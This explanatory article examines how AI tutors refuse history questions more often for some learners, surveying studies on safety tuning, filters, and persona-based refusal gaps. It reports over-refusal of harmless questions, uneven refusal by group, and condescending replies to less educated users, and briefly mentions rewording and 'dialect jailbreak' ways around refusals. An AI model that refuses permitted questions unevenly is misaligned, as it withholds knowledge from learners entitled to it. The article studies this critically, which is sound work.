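# Differential refusal of history questions by AI tutors as epistemic injustice

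## What an AI tutor is and where its refusals come from

An AI tutor is a conversational teaching system that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Gemini. A pupil types a question, and the tutor explains, sets an exercise or comments on the pupil's work. Sometimes it refuses, either by declining outright or by answering only part of the question. Many refusals are sensible, such as when a child asks how to get drugs. Refusals are harder to defend in history lessons, because the syllabus includes shootings, deportations and disputed wars.

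In an invented example, two fifteen-year-olds ask the same tutor why soldiers fired on demonstrators in Timișoara in December 1989, at the start of the Romanian Revolution. According to the tutor's stored profiles, the first pupil attends a selective city school and has parents with degrees, while the second attends a village school, receives free meals and comes from a Roma family. The first pupil gets four paragraphs on the Ceaușescu government, the shootings and what historians still dispute. The second gets two sentences about a sad and complicated time, and a suggestion to ask a teacher.

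Differential refusal is a gap of this kind in how often a tutor refuses learners who ask the same question. The second pupil learns less about her own country's past, and she cannot tell, because she never sees the first pupil's screen. Some philosophers would call this an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, learner or inquirer. No one knows how often it happens in real classrooms. There is little direct evidence, mostly from simulated learners, and the main study is a 2026 audit of history tutors on the Romanian Revolution. Researchers know much more about the process that leads tutors to refuse at all, and any difference between two pupils has to arise somewhere in that process.

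### From the question to the reply

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) represents an assistant as a function f: (S, I) → O, where S is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), I is the sequence of messages so far, and O is the reply. A second function, r(S, I, O), equals 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. A pupil controls only her own messages in I, so two pupils who type identical words can still give the model different inputs.

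The operator, the company or school that runs the tutor, usually writes the system prompt, which might tell the model to stay with the week's lesson or avoid party politics. These instructions can greatly change how often a model refuses. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models under four system prompts, using 299 requests that a child's assistant should refuse, on subjects such as self-harm and drugs. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of them under one prompt and 97.0% under another. The rate for a reasoning variant of Llama 3.3 varied much less, from 6.4% to 22.4%. The test shows how much an operator's wording can affect refusals, but it is not evidence of excessive caution about history, because the models were supposed to refuse these requests. A pupil would not normally see the system prompt, so she would have to guess why the tutor refused.

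Many tutors also keep a learner profile (age, year group, language, perhaps school or past mistakes), and the software pastes some of it into the prompt as text so that the model pitches its explanation correctly. For example, Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, prompt a maths tutor to give short, encouraging answers to a 13-year-old in Ghana, in grade 8 or 9. But text added to adjust the tone can affect the whole reply, including whether the model answers at all. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a test of whether models give different groups the same facts, 58 replies from Claude 3.5 expressed discomfort about providing facts on a topic, mostly when the person asking was a child. Other learner cues, such as a stated ethnicity or a dialect, can also shift refusal. When the profile leads to a refusal, the pupil has the least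 chance of finding out why, because she may not know that the profile exists.

Many products next run the message through an input filter, which is one kind of guardrail (any rule, classifier or trained habit that blocks or alters an answer for safety reasons). The filter may be a list of banned words, or a small model that scores each message for violence, sexual content and so on. If the score is too high, the main model never receives the question. A well-designed product then shows a prepared message instead of the error that a poorly designed one shows. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases got back only an error code indicating that a safety filter had blocked the request. *ConsistencyAI* recorded 95 errors in 37,500 queries, after up to five retries each. About 70% of the errors were on the Israeli-Palestinian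 conflict, and all of those came from two models by the French company Mistral. Technical faults look the same as blocks from outside, but they are seldom concentrated on one topic.

A model can refuse a question because of its training. Even when the model answers, an output filter can discard the reply. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that all the models it tested refused more often on sensitive topics, including political issues. It attributed Claude 4 Opus's especially high refusal rate on biology to separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside the model.

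Users cannot easily tell these stages apart. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two published pieces on the military use of AI in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and gave a fuller reason only when she pressed it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok produced summaries. This is one user's experience in a student paper, and a chatbot's account of its own refusal is poor evidence of the cause. She could not tell whether the instructions, a filter or the model had stopped the summary, and a pupil could not tell either.

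### How safety tuning teaches a model to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, most of it from the web, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to decline requests. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. In instruction fine-tuning, they show it requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or other models) compare two replies to the same request, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety tuning is the part of this work that teaches a model to withhold or soften answers that someone has judged harmful, and its training data includes requests for which the good reply is a refusal.

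*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a sample of 256 entries from a published safety-tuning dataset and found that most of the example refusals in it open with a stock phrase and give the reason afterwards. A model writes its reply one word at a time, so when a reply opens this way, the refusal is set before the model writes any reasoning about the particular question.

The examples don't define a clear rule either. Von Recum and colleagues reviewed the big laboratories' published methods and found that they mostly leave "harmful" undefined. In an influential early Anthropic method, for example, annotators picked the less harmful of two replies, and their choices became the definition. The companies keep most of the data private, so outsiders can observe that a model refuses questions about, say, the methods of a secret police, but they can't check whether anybody intended it to.

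Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is a predictable side effect of training a model to refuse harmful ones. A pupil who asks how interrogators broke prisoners in the 1950s uses much the same words as someone who wants to hurt a person now. If the model has learned to refuse based on those words, it will refuse the pupil too.

### Cannot, should not, not in this lesson

Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals into 16 categories in two groups. "Cannot" refusals come from a limit of the system: it lacks the information, the request makes no sense, or it lacks the necessary tool. "Should not" refusals come from concerns about law, privacy, danger or decency, or from a system prompt in which the developer has told the model to avoid something.

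An AI tutor may decline a question for lack of ability, on policy, or because of a topic limit. Suppose a pupil asks how many people died in her town in a certain uprising. "I have no reliable figures for your town" is a refusal for lack of ability, and it may well be the best reply available. "I can't discuss violent content" is a refusal on policy. "Let's get back to the causes of the First World War" enforces a topic limit, as human teachers often do. Better source material would fix the first kind, but the other two require a change to a rule or a training method. The stated reason is an unreliable guide to the real one, since a model may have been trained to avoid a subject even when its reply is that it has no information.

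The reason given for a refusal still matters to the person who reads it. Li and colleagues distinguish refusals that give no reason from those that appeal to the model's abilities, the provider's rules, or ethics. Most of the 16 models they tested appealed mainly to ethics, which places the fault in the request. The requests in that study were harmful, but a pupil who gets the same wording after a fair question about a massacre is led to believe it was wrong to ask.

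Refusals can also be partial. Of the replies Li and colleagues collected, 17% complied fully and 4% complied partially, giving a recognisable part of what the user wanted but no more. The coders judged replies by what they delivered, not what they announced, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and then don't give one. Von Recum and colleagues settle doubtful cases by vote, counting a reply as a refusal when the share of annotators who call it one reaches a set threshold. Some cases are still hard to classify. The two vague sentences given to the second pupil in the Timișoara example could count as an answer, a partial refusal or a polite full refusal, and an auditor who counts only stock phrases would miss them.

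### A filtered tutor in the field

Rori, the maths tutor that Levonian and colleagues studied, is an example of this filtering. It runs on WhatsApp, and its users are mainly middle-school pupils from low-income families in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. The team added a short conversation, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to persuade new users that ability grows with practice.

Every message in that conversation, from the pupil or the model, goes through a safety filter. The filter first checks the message against a list of unambiguous swear words. The team knew that a list is rigid but kept it because teachers and parents can reason about it more easily than about a statistical score. OpenAI's moderation model then scores the message from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harmful content. To set the thresholds for these scores, the team had 17 educators and designers try to provoke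 the system in 57 conversations.

The software's response depends on the category. If a message is low-risk, such as an insult, the software removes it from the conversation and asks the pupil to continue with something more appropriate. If a message is high-risk (self-harm, threats, sexual content involving minors), the software ends the chat. It tells the pupil that "a real person needs to look at this", that someone may get in touch, and that Rori will not reply until then. The pupil therefore learns that something she wrote ended the chat, which is more than Copilot first told El Touny, but she isn't told which category her message fell into.

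Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students exchanged 126,278 messages with the system. The filter flagged fewer than 8 messages in 10,000. The researchers read all 27 flagged conversations and thought every flagged message deserved some correction. Only one message triggered the high-risk response, and it did so by mistake, because the student had used violent language but shown no sign of self-harm. The researchers also looked at student messages that fell just below the threshold. In 40 of these conversations, the student had written something that called for caution or a mild rebuke, and in three of those 40 the model let it pass or equivocated.

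These reassuring figures for a filter probably don't carry over to history. The conversation was short and scripted, and it was about effort and maths, which pupils rarely need violent words to discuss. In a lesson on the Holocaust or the Rwandan genocide, nearly every good question contains such words, so a threshold that suits a maths tutor could interrupt the lesson. Levonian and colleagues ask how a tutor should treat contentious political or historical topics. They observe that acknowledging several valid opinions is often good teaching but quite wrong in egregious cases, and they leave the matter to future research. They did not report whether the filter flagged some groups of pupils more than others.

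### Google's rules for history and politics

*Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 model with extra training for one-to-one teaching. Gemini has since gone through several generations, so the paper is best read as an early record of how a large developer approached AI tutoring.

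The tutor's policies include "neutrality of viewpoint", which Jurenka and colleagues call especially important in history and politics. When the tutor repeats an opinion from the lesson material, it should not present it as fact but say whose opinion it is and where it appears, with a timestamp if the source is a video. This rule, which is sound for historians too, governs how the tutor answers and does not permit it to stay silent. But when the evidence strongly favours one account, as it may on the question of who gave an order to shoot, neutrality between the accounts would mislead the pupil. A model that can't distinguish such cases from matters of opinion may give a vague reply as the safest way to comply.

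To enforce the policies, the team added safety tuning to Gemini's own, using example answers to harmful requests across many school subjects. Products that use the tutor also filter its inputs, its outputs and the lesson materials it may draw on. For harmful requests unrelated to the lesson, the team wanted the tutor to refuse briefly and return quickly to the subject. In one example, from an electronics lesson, an early version praised the harmful question before refusing to answer it, because its training data was full of encouragement. The approved reply was, "I cannot answer this question. Let's talk about electronic devices!"

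The tutor gives no reason in that reply, and perhaps a harmful request deserves none. But the topic limit also helped to block harmful requests. Jurenka and colleagues report that the tutor did much better on a standard test of toxic output when it had lesson material, because it could then reject most of the test's prompts as off-topic. A history pupil who strays from industrial growth to the deportations of the same decade could get the same reply, and she would not know whether the tutor refused because her question was dangerous or because it came too early in the course.

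### What the model holds back

When a model declines a question, the natural guess is that it had nothing accurate to offer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested that guess with opinion surveys. They took 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and put them to 26 models. They classed 47 of the questions as benign (how important is family in your life?) and 29 as sensitive, meaning that safety tuning commonly targets the subject. The rest fell in between. A model's accuracy on a question is

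1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min)

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the average answer of people in that country, and the denominator is the width of the answer scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Models that had gone through the full training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. To see where the difference came from, Zahraei and colleagues used models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. These are the results on sensitive questions for one of them, OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters:

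| Stage of training | Refusal rate | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After instruction fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The base model's figure needs to be read with care, because several models at early stages often fail to answer, and do so about as much on benign questions as on sensitive ones. After fine-tuning, refusal nearly quadruples, while accuracy rises and then stays level. If training had destroyed the knowledge, accuracy should have fallen. The researchers also checked whether later models only looked more accurate because they skipped the hard questions. Accuracy still rose when they compared only the questions that the smaller OLMo answered at every stage.

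Zahraei and colleagues then used the probabilities a model assigned to the permitted answers, at the moment it began to refuse, to calculate the average answer it would have given. These hidden answers scored 0.718 for accuracy, against 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. They call this the "alignment veto", in which the model has formed a fairly accurate answer but safety tuning stops the model from giving it. Experiments support this explanation. In one Llama model, strengthening or weakening an internal signal for refusal moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. Sometimes rewording the question was enough to get an answer. The Arabic model ALLaM refused to rate how justifiable terrorism is on a scale from 1 to 10 when asked to reply as an Egyptian. When asked what an average Egyptian would say, it answered 1, close to the survey average of 1.1.

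Refusal and accuracy varied a good deal with the topic:

| Topic | Questions | Refusal rate | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

Zahraei and colleagues interpret the LGBTQ+ questions as a case of withheld knowledge and the gender-equality questions as a case of missing or skewed knowledge. The topic averages don't support this distinction, since accuracy is 0.58 for both. Their evidence from individual questions is better. They class 11 of the 29 as suppressed, 9 as skewed and 9 as unproblematic. Domestic violence fits the idea of suppression better, because models refused more than a quarter of the time and were close to the surveys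 when they did answer.

The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is small and rests on 29 questions. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average gap vanished, although the full distribution of hidden answers was still closer to the human one. The refusal labels were also noisy. Three people checked 500 replies that an automatic judge had marked as refusals and found a real answer in 27.2% of them, often a disclaimer followed by a number. Correcting for this across all 26 models reduced the extra refusal on sensitive questions from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5, however, refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones and was the most accurate model on them, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

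These were also surveys of opinion, such as what Egyptians think about terrorism. Nobody has run the same test on historical facts, such as what happened in a given square on a given night. A similar gate probably operates there, since much of contested history is about violence, religion and ethnicity, but this is an inference.

### What the filters remove

Before training, developers run web text through filters that remove whatever looks toxic or obscene, so some material never reaches the model. A model can't teach from a memoir that a filter removed, and to a pupil the loss would look like ignorance or a thin answer.

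In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such filters and three guardrails that screen messages in running products: Meta's Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They used English sentences from the web that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails.

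Those percentages are easy to misuse, because they rest on the decisions of two linguistics undergraduates, who agreed with each other 85% of the time. The researchers also deliberately filled the sample with sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the share of wrongly flagged text on the web at large could be quite different. The annotators' reasons for keeping sentences are at least as interesting for a history teacher, because school history consists largely of the kinds of material they wanted to keep. In 54 cases they kept a sentence because removing it would lose a political viewpoint, and in 16 because it was first-person testimony.

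The systems also flagged sentences about some groups more often than others. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The rates were 30.1% for women, 19.4% for men and 95.9% for Central Americans. All these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary prose is flagged. The Central American result may be largely due to a particular kind of web page, since a list of sexual terms caught 99.3% of those sentences, while the two classifiers for toxic and abusive language caught 8.1% and 0.4%.

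Even with those reservations, the audit suggests one way differential refusal could arise without a stored profile. A pupil who mentions who she is when asking a question adds words that some guardrails treat as a warning sign. Stranisci and colleagues tested sentences from the web, not pupils, so this possibility still needs to be checked. The outcome would also depend on the product. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. A school that changed its supplier could change which questions its pupils can ask without anyone there deciding to.

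## How information about the learner changes the refusal rate

Either the group a pupil asks about or the group she belongs to can trigger a guardrail. A pupil in Bucharest might ask why the Romanian government deported Roma to Transnistria in 1942, which makes Roma the subject of her question. If she asks about the Berlin Wall and her stored profile describes her as Roma, the group appears only in her profile. Researchers mostly study these two cases separately. They test the effect of the subject by changing only the group named in a request, and the effect of the asker by keeping the request fixed and changing the persona, a written description of an invented user.

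For a minority pupil, the topic of a question and her identity sometimes coincide, because some history lessons are about her own people. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports such a case from an audit of 21 open-weight models. In one test message, the writer says that Judaism is their heritage and that they are proud to be Jewish. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory, although the message insults nobody. The model may have reacted to the word "Jewish" or to the writer being Jewish, and one refusal isn't enough to tell which.

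### Refusals that depend on the subject

Some of the clearest evidence that refusal depends on which group a request is about comes from requests that a model should refuse. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 800 templates for malicious requests, such as a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve education or healthcare. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

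An ideal model would have refused all the requests. Among religions, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Transgender men and women drew more refusals than other genders, except in GPT-4o, where the differences between genders were not statistically significant. The effects of combined identities did not simply add together. For example, the refusal rate for Mexican men fell between the rates for Mexicans and for men.

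In this test, a refusal protects the group named in the prompt. But a model that also refused harmless questions about that group would hurt a history pupil, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that some models do refuse harmless prompts. On a set of machine-written statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jews and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 3.32% of the same harmless prompts.

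Raw comparisons between subjects can mislead, because a test set may contain more hateful prompts about some groups than about others. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about group A are toxic, and 40% of those about group B, the model will refuse 32% of the first set and 23% of the second. It will look biased when it is not. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating each group's refusal rate as if its prompts had the same mix as the whole test set:

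P(R | adj(C)) = Σₜ P(R | C, t) · P(t)

Here R is a refusal, C is the group, and t is the prompt type (toxic or harmless). If half the prompts in the whole set are toxic, both groups in the example have a refusal rate of 27.5% and the gap disappears.

In the real data, the correction was at most 1.16 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. So the make-up of the test set had inflated some of the differences between groups. It can't explain the 16.32% figure for prompts about Jews, because that figure covers only harmless prompts, though even harmless prompts may differ in how close they come to an insult. History questions have the same problem. Questions about a people who suffered a genocide contain more words for killing than questions about other peoples, so a model that reacted only to violent words would still refuse them more often.

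### Refusals that depend on the asker

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT. In each conversation, the user first gave an introduction that revealed their politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team. The user then asked for a political argument or for information that OpenAI's rules restricted.

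GPT-3.5 refused political requests more often when they conflicted with the persona's politics. It refused right-leaning requests from conservative personas 44% of the time and from liberal personas 76% of the time. For left-leaning requests, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. Asian-American personas were refused most often for every type of request, and women were refused more often than men when they asked for restricted information.

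These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would meet, because Li, Chen and Saphra kept only borderline requests, which the model had refused for at least one of 22 trial personas but not for all. Each group also had just five personas, which GPT-3.5 itself had written. When the researchers compared two sets of Black personas with each other, and two sets of White ones, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between sets that shared an identity. Some of the differences between ethnic groups or genders on those requests may therefore come from the wording of a few biographies. On political requests, sets with the same identity did not differ significantly.

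Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used questions closer to schoolwork. They put 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions to three models, all in multiple-choice form and each after a short biography of the user. A reply counted as a refusal if it chose none of the answers. These are the percentages of questions refused:

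| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused less educated foreigners about three times as often as users with no biography, but showed no such increase for less educated Americans or well-educated foreigners. The other two models' refusal rates did not rise for any group. All three models date from early 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

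The tone of Claude's refusals was a worse problem than their number. When the researchers read the refusals, they marked 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users as condescending, patronising or mocking, against under 1% for highly educated users. One began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" The researchers also listed topics on which Claude refused less educated users from Iran or Russia but answered other users. Most are scientific or medical, such as nuclear power and anatomy, but the list includes Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They compiled it by reading replies and did not count refusals by topic, so the list shows that Claude refused some historical questions in this way but not how often.

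The largest gap in refusal rates in this literature comes from a survey about abortion. *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to fill in a 20-item questionnaire on abortion stigma as 627 invented American women. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused outright. It refused for 75.0% of personas whose race was "Other" (30 of 40), 17.6% of Black personas, 13.1% of Hispanic ones and 8.1% of White ones (20 of 246). Refusal was slightly more strongly associated with schooling than with race. The model refused for 61.2% of personas who had not finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college.

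These figures are weak evidence of how refusals depend on who is asking. The researchers told the model to play the woman, not to answer her. They gave it the questionnaire three times for each persona and counted the persona as refused if the model refused even once. It refused 8% to 10% of personas in each run, but only 17 of the 627 in all three. The attributes also overlap. At least 28 of the 35 personas aged 15 to 18 had no education beyond high school, because the researchers had ruled out implausible combinations, so a table that sorts refusals by one attribute at a time can't separate the effect of age from that of education.

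### Newer models and political questions

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested more recent models on politics. They built 2,700 user profiles by combining ideology, race, gender, age and education, and put each profile in front of questions from the national election surveys of Britain, the United States and Australia. The model had to answer on a five-point scale. Their main interest was whether models shift their opinions towards the user's, but they also recorded refusals. Five models refused at least 1% of the time on the first attempt:

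| Model | Refused overall | Topic with most refusals | Widest gap between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Gaza (59%) | Indigenous 43%, mixed race 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Abortion (72%) | Conservative 26%, politically neutral 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Abortion (23%) | Conservative 13%, liberal 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Abortion (30%) | None above 5 points |
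| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Abortion (17%) | None above 5 points |

The other open-weight models in this part of the study, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Large, refused less than 1% of the time. Many current models refuse such questions too rarely for their outright refusal rates to differ much between groups.

The remaining gaps in refusal rates don't consistently disadvantage minorities, which is evidence against the view that safety tuning always withholds answers from disadvantaged groups. Llama 4 Scout refused White personas most often (11.9%), with Indigenous personas close behind (11.2%), and Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused White personas most often (22.0%). Both models refused conservative personas more often than liberal ones. Gemini treated personas less evenly than the table suggests. After repeated attempts, many of its replies still gave a general overview of the issue and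 no rating. It failed to give a usable rating for 47% of prompts with conservative personas and 37% of those with liberal ones, a difference that doesn't appear in a count of outright refusals.

The two studies' results for Llama 3.1 8B differ widely. In the abortion survey, its refusal rate ranged from 4% to 61% depending on the persona's schooling. On the political questions, the differences by education, age and gender were only 2 to 6 percentage points. How biased the model looks by education can therefore depend on the task, so neither result can safely be applied to a lesson on the French Revolution.

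The study also includes a rare case in which the persona belongs to the group the questions are about. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous personas far more often overall than those of any other race, and the gap was wide on most topics. On the war in Ukraine, it refused Indigenous personas 60.3% of the time and White ones 32.1%. But on Indigenous rights, it refused Indigenous personas 44.1% of the time, White ones 48.1% and Hispanic ones 56.6%. The Indigenous rate was the lowest of the five groups for which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues list rates by topic. One would expect the opposite if belonging to a group and asking about it each added to the risk of refusal. This is one result from one small model, on survey questions about Australian policy, so it offers no reassurance about history lessons.

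### Stating an identity and sounding like one

An AI tutor may learn who a pupil is from a stored profile or from the way she writes. Haq and Saldías compared these two sources in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In three versions of the prompt, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three versions left out the biography and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The Wikipedia text was in standard English in all six.

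Qwen never refused, so the study's findings about refusals concern only Gemma. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when told that the user was Black than when told that he was White, and 1.8 points less likely when told that he was Singaporean. Refusals were much rarer in the versions without a biography. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypasses the model's guardrails.

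Their own counts support a narrower conclusion. There were about 2,200 prompts in each version, and Gemma evaded this many:

| Version | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 630 |
| African American English, no biography | 116 |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 |

African American English drew slightly more evasions than standard English, and only Singlish drew fewer. Most of the fall in refusals came from leaving out the biography, not from adding a dialect. The White and Singaporean biographies account for the remaining 848 evasions, an average of 424 each, more than four times the figure for standard English with no biography. Stating any identity seems to have raised refusals, and identifying the learner as Black raised them most.

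Many of these replies may also have had nothing to do with safety. Of the 1,743 that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds, and 15 of those followed the White biography. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. When the prompt is half a sentence from Wikipedia, such a request may reflect confusion rather than caution. A pupil would get no answer in either case, but the remedy would be different.

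### Four explanations

Suppose that a tutor does refuse one pupil more than another. Researchers have offered or implied at least four reasons why a model might do this, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What should raise refusals | What should remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred age | Signs that the user is a child, mainly on violence, sex or drugs | Comparing pupils of the same stated age |
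| Inferred ability | Signs of little schooling or weak English, mainly on hard questions | Stating that both pupils get good marks |
| Inferred politics | A clash between the user's supposed politics and the slant of the question | Asking a question with no slant |
| Reaction to group names | The name of certain groups, in the profile or in the question | Giving the same information without the name |

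Age is the most innocent of these factors. Developers want models to be careful with children, which would explain why Claude 3.5 expressed discomfort mainly to them in *ConsistencyAI*. In the abortion survey, Llama-3.1-8B refused 60.0% of personas aged 15 to 18, and some of its refusals mentioned that the prompt involved a minor. But a rule about children would not explain why it also refused 34.2% of women over 40 and only 6.6% of women aged 19 to 24.

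Age doesn't explain GPT-3.5's refusals well either. When personas asked for restricted information, its refusal rates for teenagers and people aged 35 to 44 did not differ significantly, though it refused people aged 55 to 64 less often. It did word its refusals to teenagers differently, using fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and more often steering the conversation elsewhere. In a classroom, age could explain a gap in refusals between two fifteen-year-olds only if the model guessed from other cues, such as simple spelling, that one of them was younger.

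Claude's replies give some direct support to the idea that a model withholds answers from users it treats as less able. In many cases Claude 3 Opus told a less educated user that it couldn't answer confidently given "the background you shared", then gave the correct answer to a highly educated one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may reward a model for withholding an answer that might mislead the user, though they did not test this. Schooling alone doesn't explain the refusals, however, because they did not rise for less educated Americans. The biographies of many less educated foreigners in the study also described them as speaking poor English, so the model may have responded to the combination. In the abortion survey, women with a college degree drew more refusals (17.3%) than women with some college (4.2%), the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

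The evidence for inferred politics is more systematic. Li, Chen and Saphra measured it by recording how often GPT-3.5 refused each request from each persona. For a persona q, this gives a list of refusal rates, r_q. They then compared the list with the average lists for openly conservative personas (r_C) and openly liberal ones (r_L), and averaged the difference over all personas in a group:

guardrail conservatism = average of [ρ(r_q, r_C) − ρ(r_q, r_L)]

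The score ρ is a correlation, and a higher value means that the model's refusals to a group look more like its refusals to conservatives. The scores followed American voting patterns, with older personas above younger ones, men above women, and White personas above Black ones. The Cuban-American persona scored −0.054, above the other Hispanic personas (−0.212 to −0.280), and Cuban Americans are also more Republican than other Hispanic Americans. Among football fans, a team's score correlated moderately (0.42) with how conservative its supporters are.

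This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 treated some users as though they had stated their politics when they had not. The results for newer models are less clear. Both Llama models refused conservatives more than liberals on every topic, even though the election-survey questions avoided partisan wording. A model that refused only when the question clashed with the user's politics should have treated all personas alike, so this looks more like a reaction to the word "conservative" than to such a clash. The associations that Li, Chen and Saphra found are also American, and none of these studies checked what politics, if any, a model associates with a Roma pupil or a village school.

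The fourth explanation is that a guardrail may have learned that certain group names often appear near abuse, which doesn't require it to guess anything about the user. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues and Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless prompts about Jews both fit this explanation. So does the dialect study's finding that the word "Black" in a biography raised refusals, while an instruction in African American English hardly did.

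Group names may also explain the result on Indigenous rights. If the name itself triggers refusals, a question that already contains it should narrow the gap between askers, because the word appears in the prompt whoever is asking. The gap did close, but it also reversed, which the explanation doesn't predict. The explanation also doesn't account for the highest refusal rate in the abortion survey. The prompt for those personas inserted the survey's own category, so it probably described an "Other" woman and named no group. Perhaps the model reacted to the odd phrase.

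All of these studies used invented users, and none tested a history tutor, which the 2026 audit on the Romanian Revolution was designed to do. More than one explanation can also apply at once, and an ordinary school profile mixes their cues. In the Timișoara example both pupils are fifteen, so a stated age can't explain the shorter answer. The second pupil's village school might act as a sign of low ability, her poverty as a sign of politics, and the word "Roma" as a trigger in itself. A tester would have to change those details one at a time to find out which of them affected the answer.

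## The audit of history tutors on the Romanian Revolution of 1989

*The Paternalistic Filter* (2026), an audit by Popovici, Ionascu and Dumitran, comes closest to testing the Timișoara example. They set up four language models as history tutors, described five pupils to them, and collected 1,800 replies about the Romanian Revolution. Their most striking figure is that models blocked 76.7% of requests from "low-tier" students, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which requests it covers and how often the same models refused everyone else. Another result depends on whether the tutors mention the "coup theory", which Romanians have argued about since 1989.

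### What Romanians dispute about 1989

The protests began in Timișoara in mid-December, when people gathered to stop the eviction of László Tőkés, a pastor from the Hungarian minority. Soldiers fired on the crowds. On 21 December a rally in Bucharest turned against the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. He fled the next day, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on 25 December. By then a new body, the National Salvation Front, had taken power under Ion Iliescu, a senior communist whom Ceaușescu had sidelined years before.

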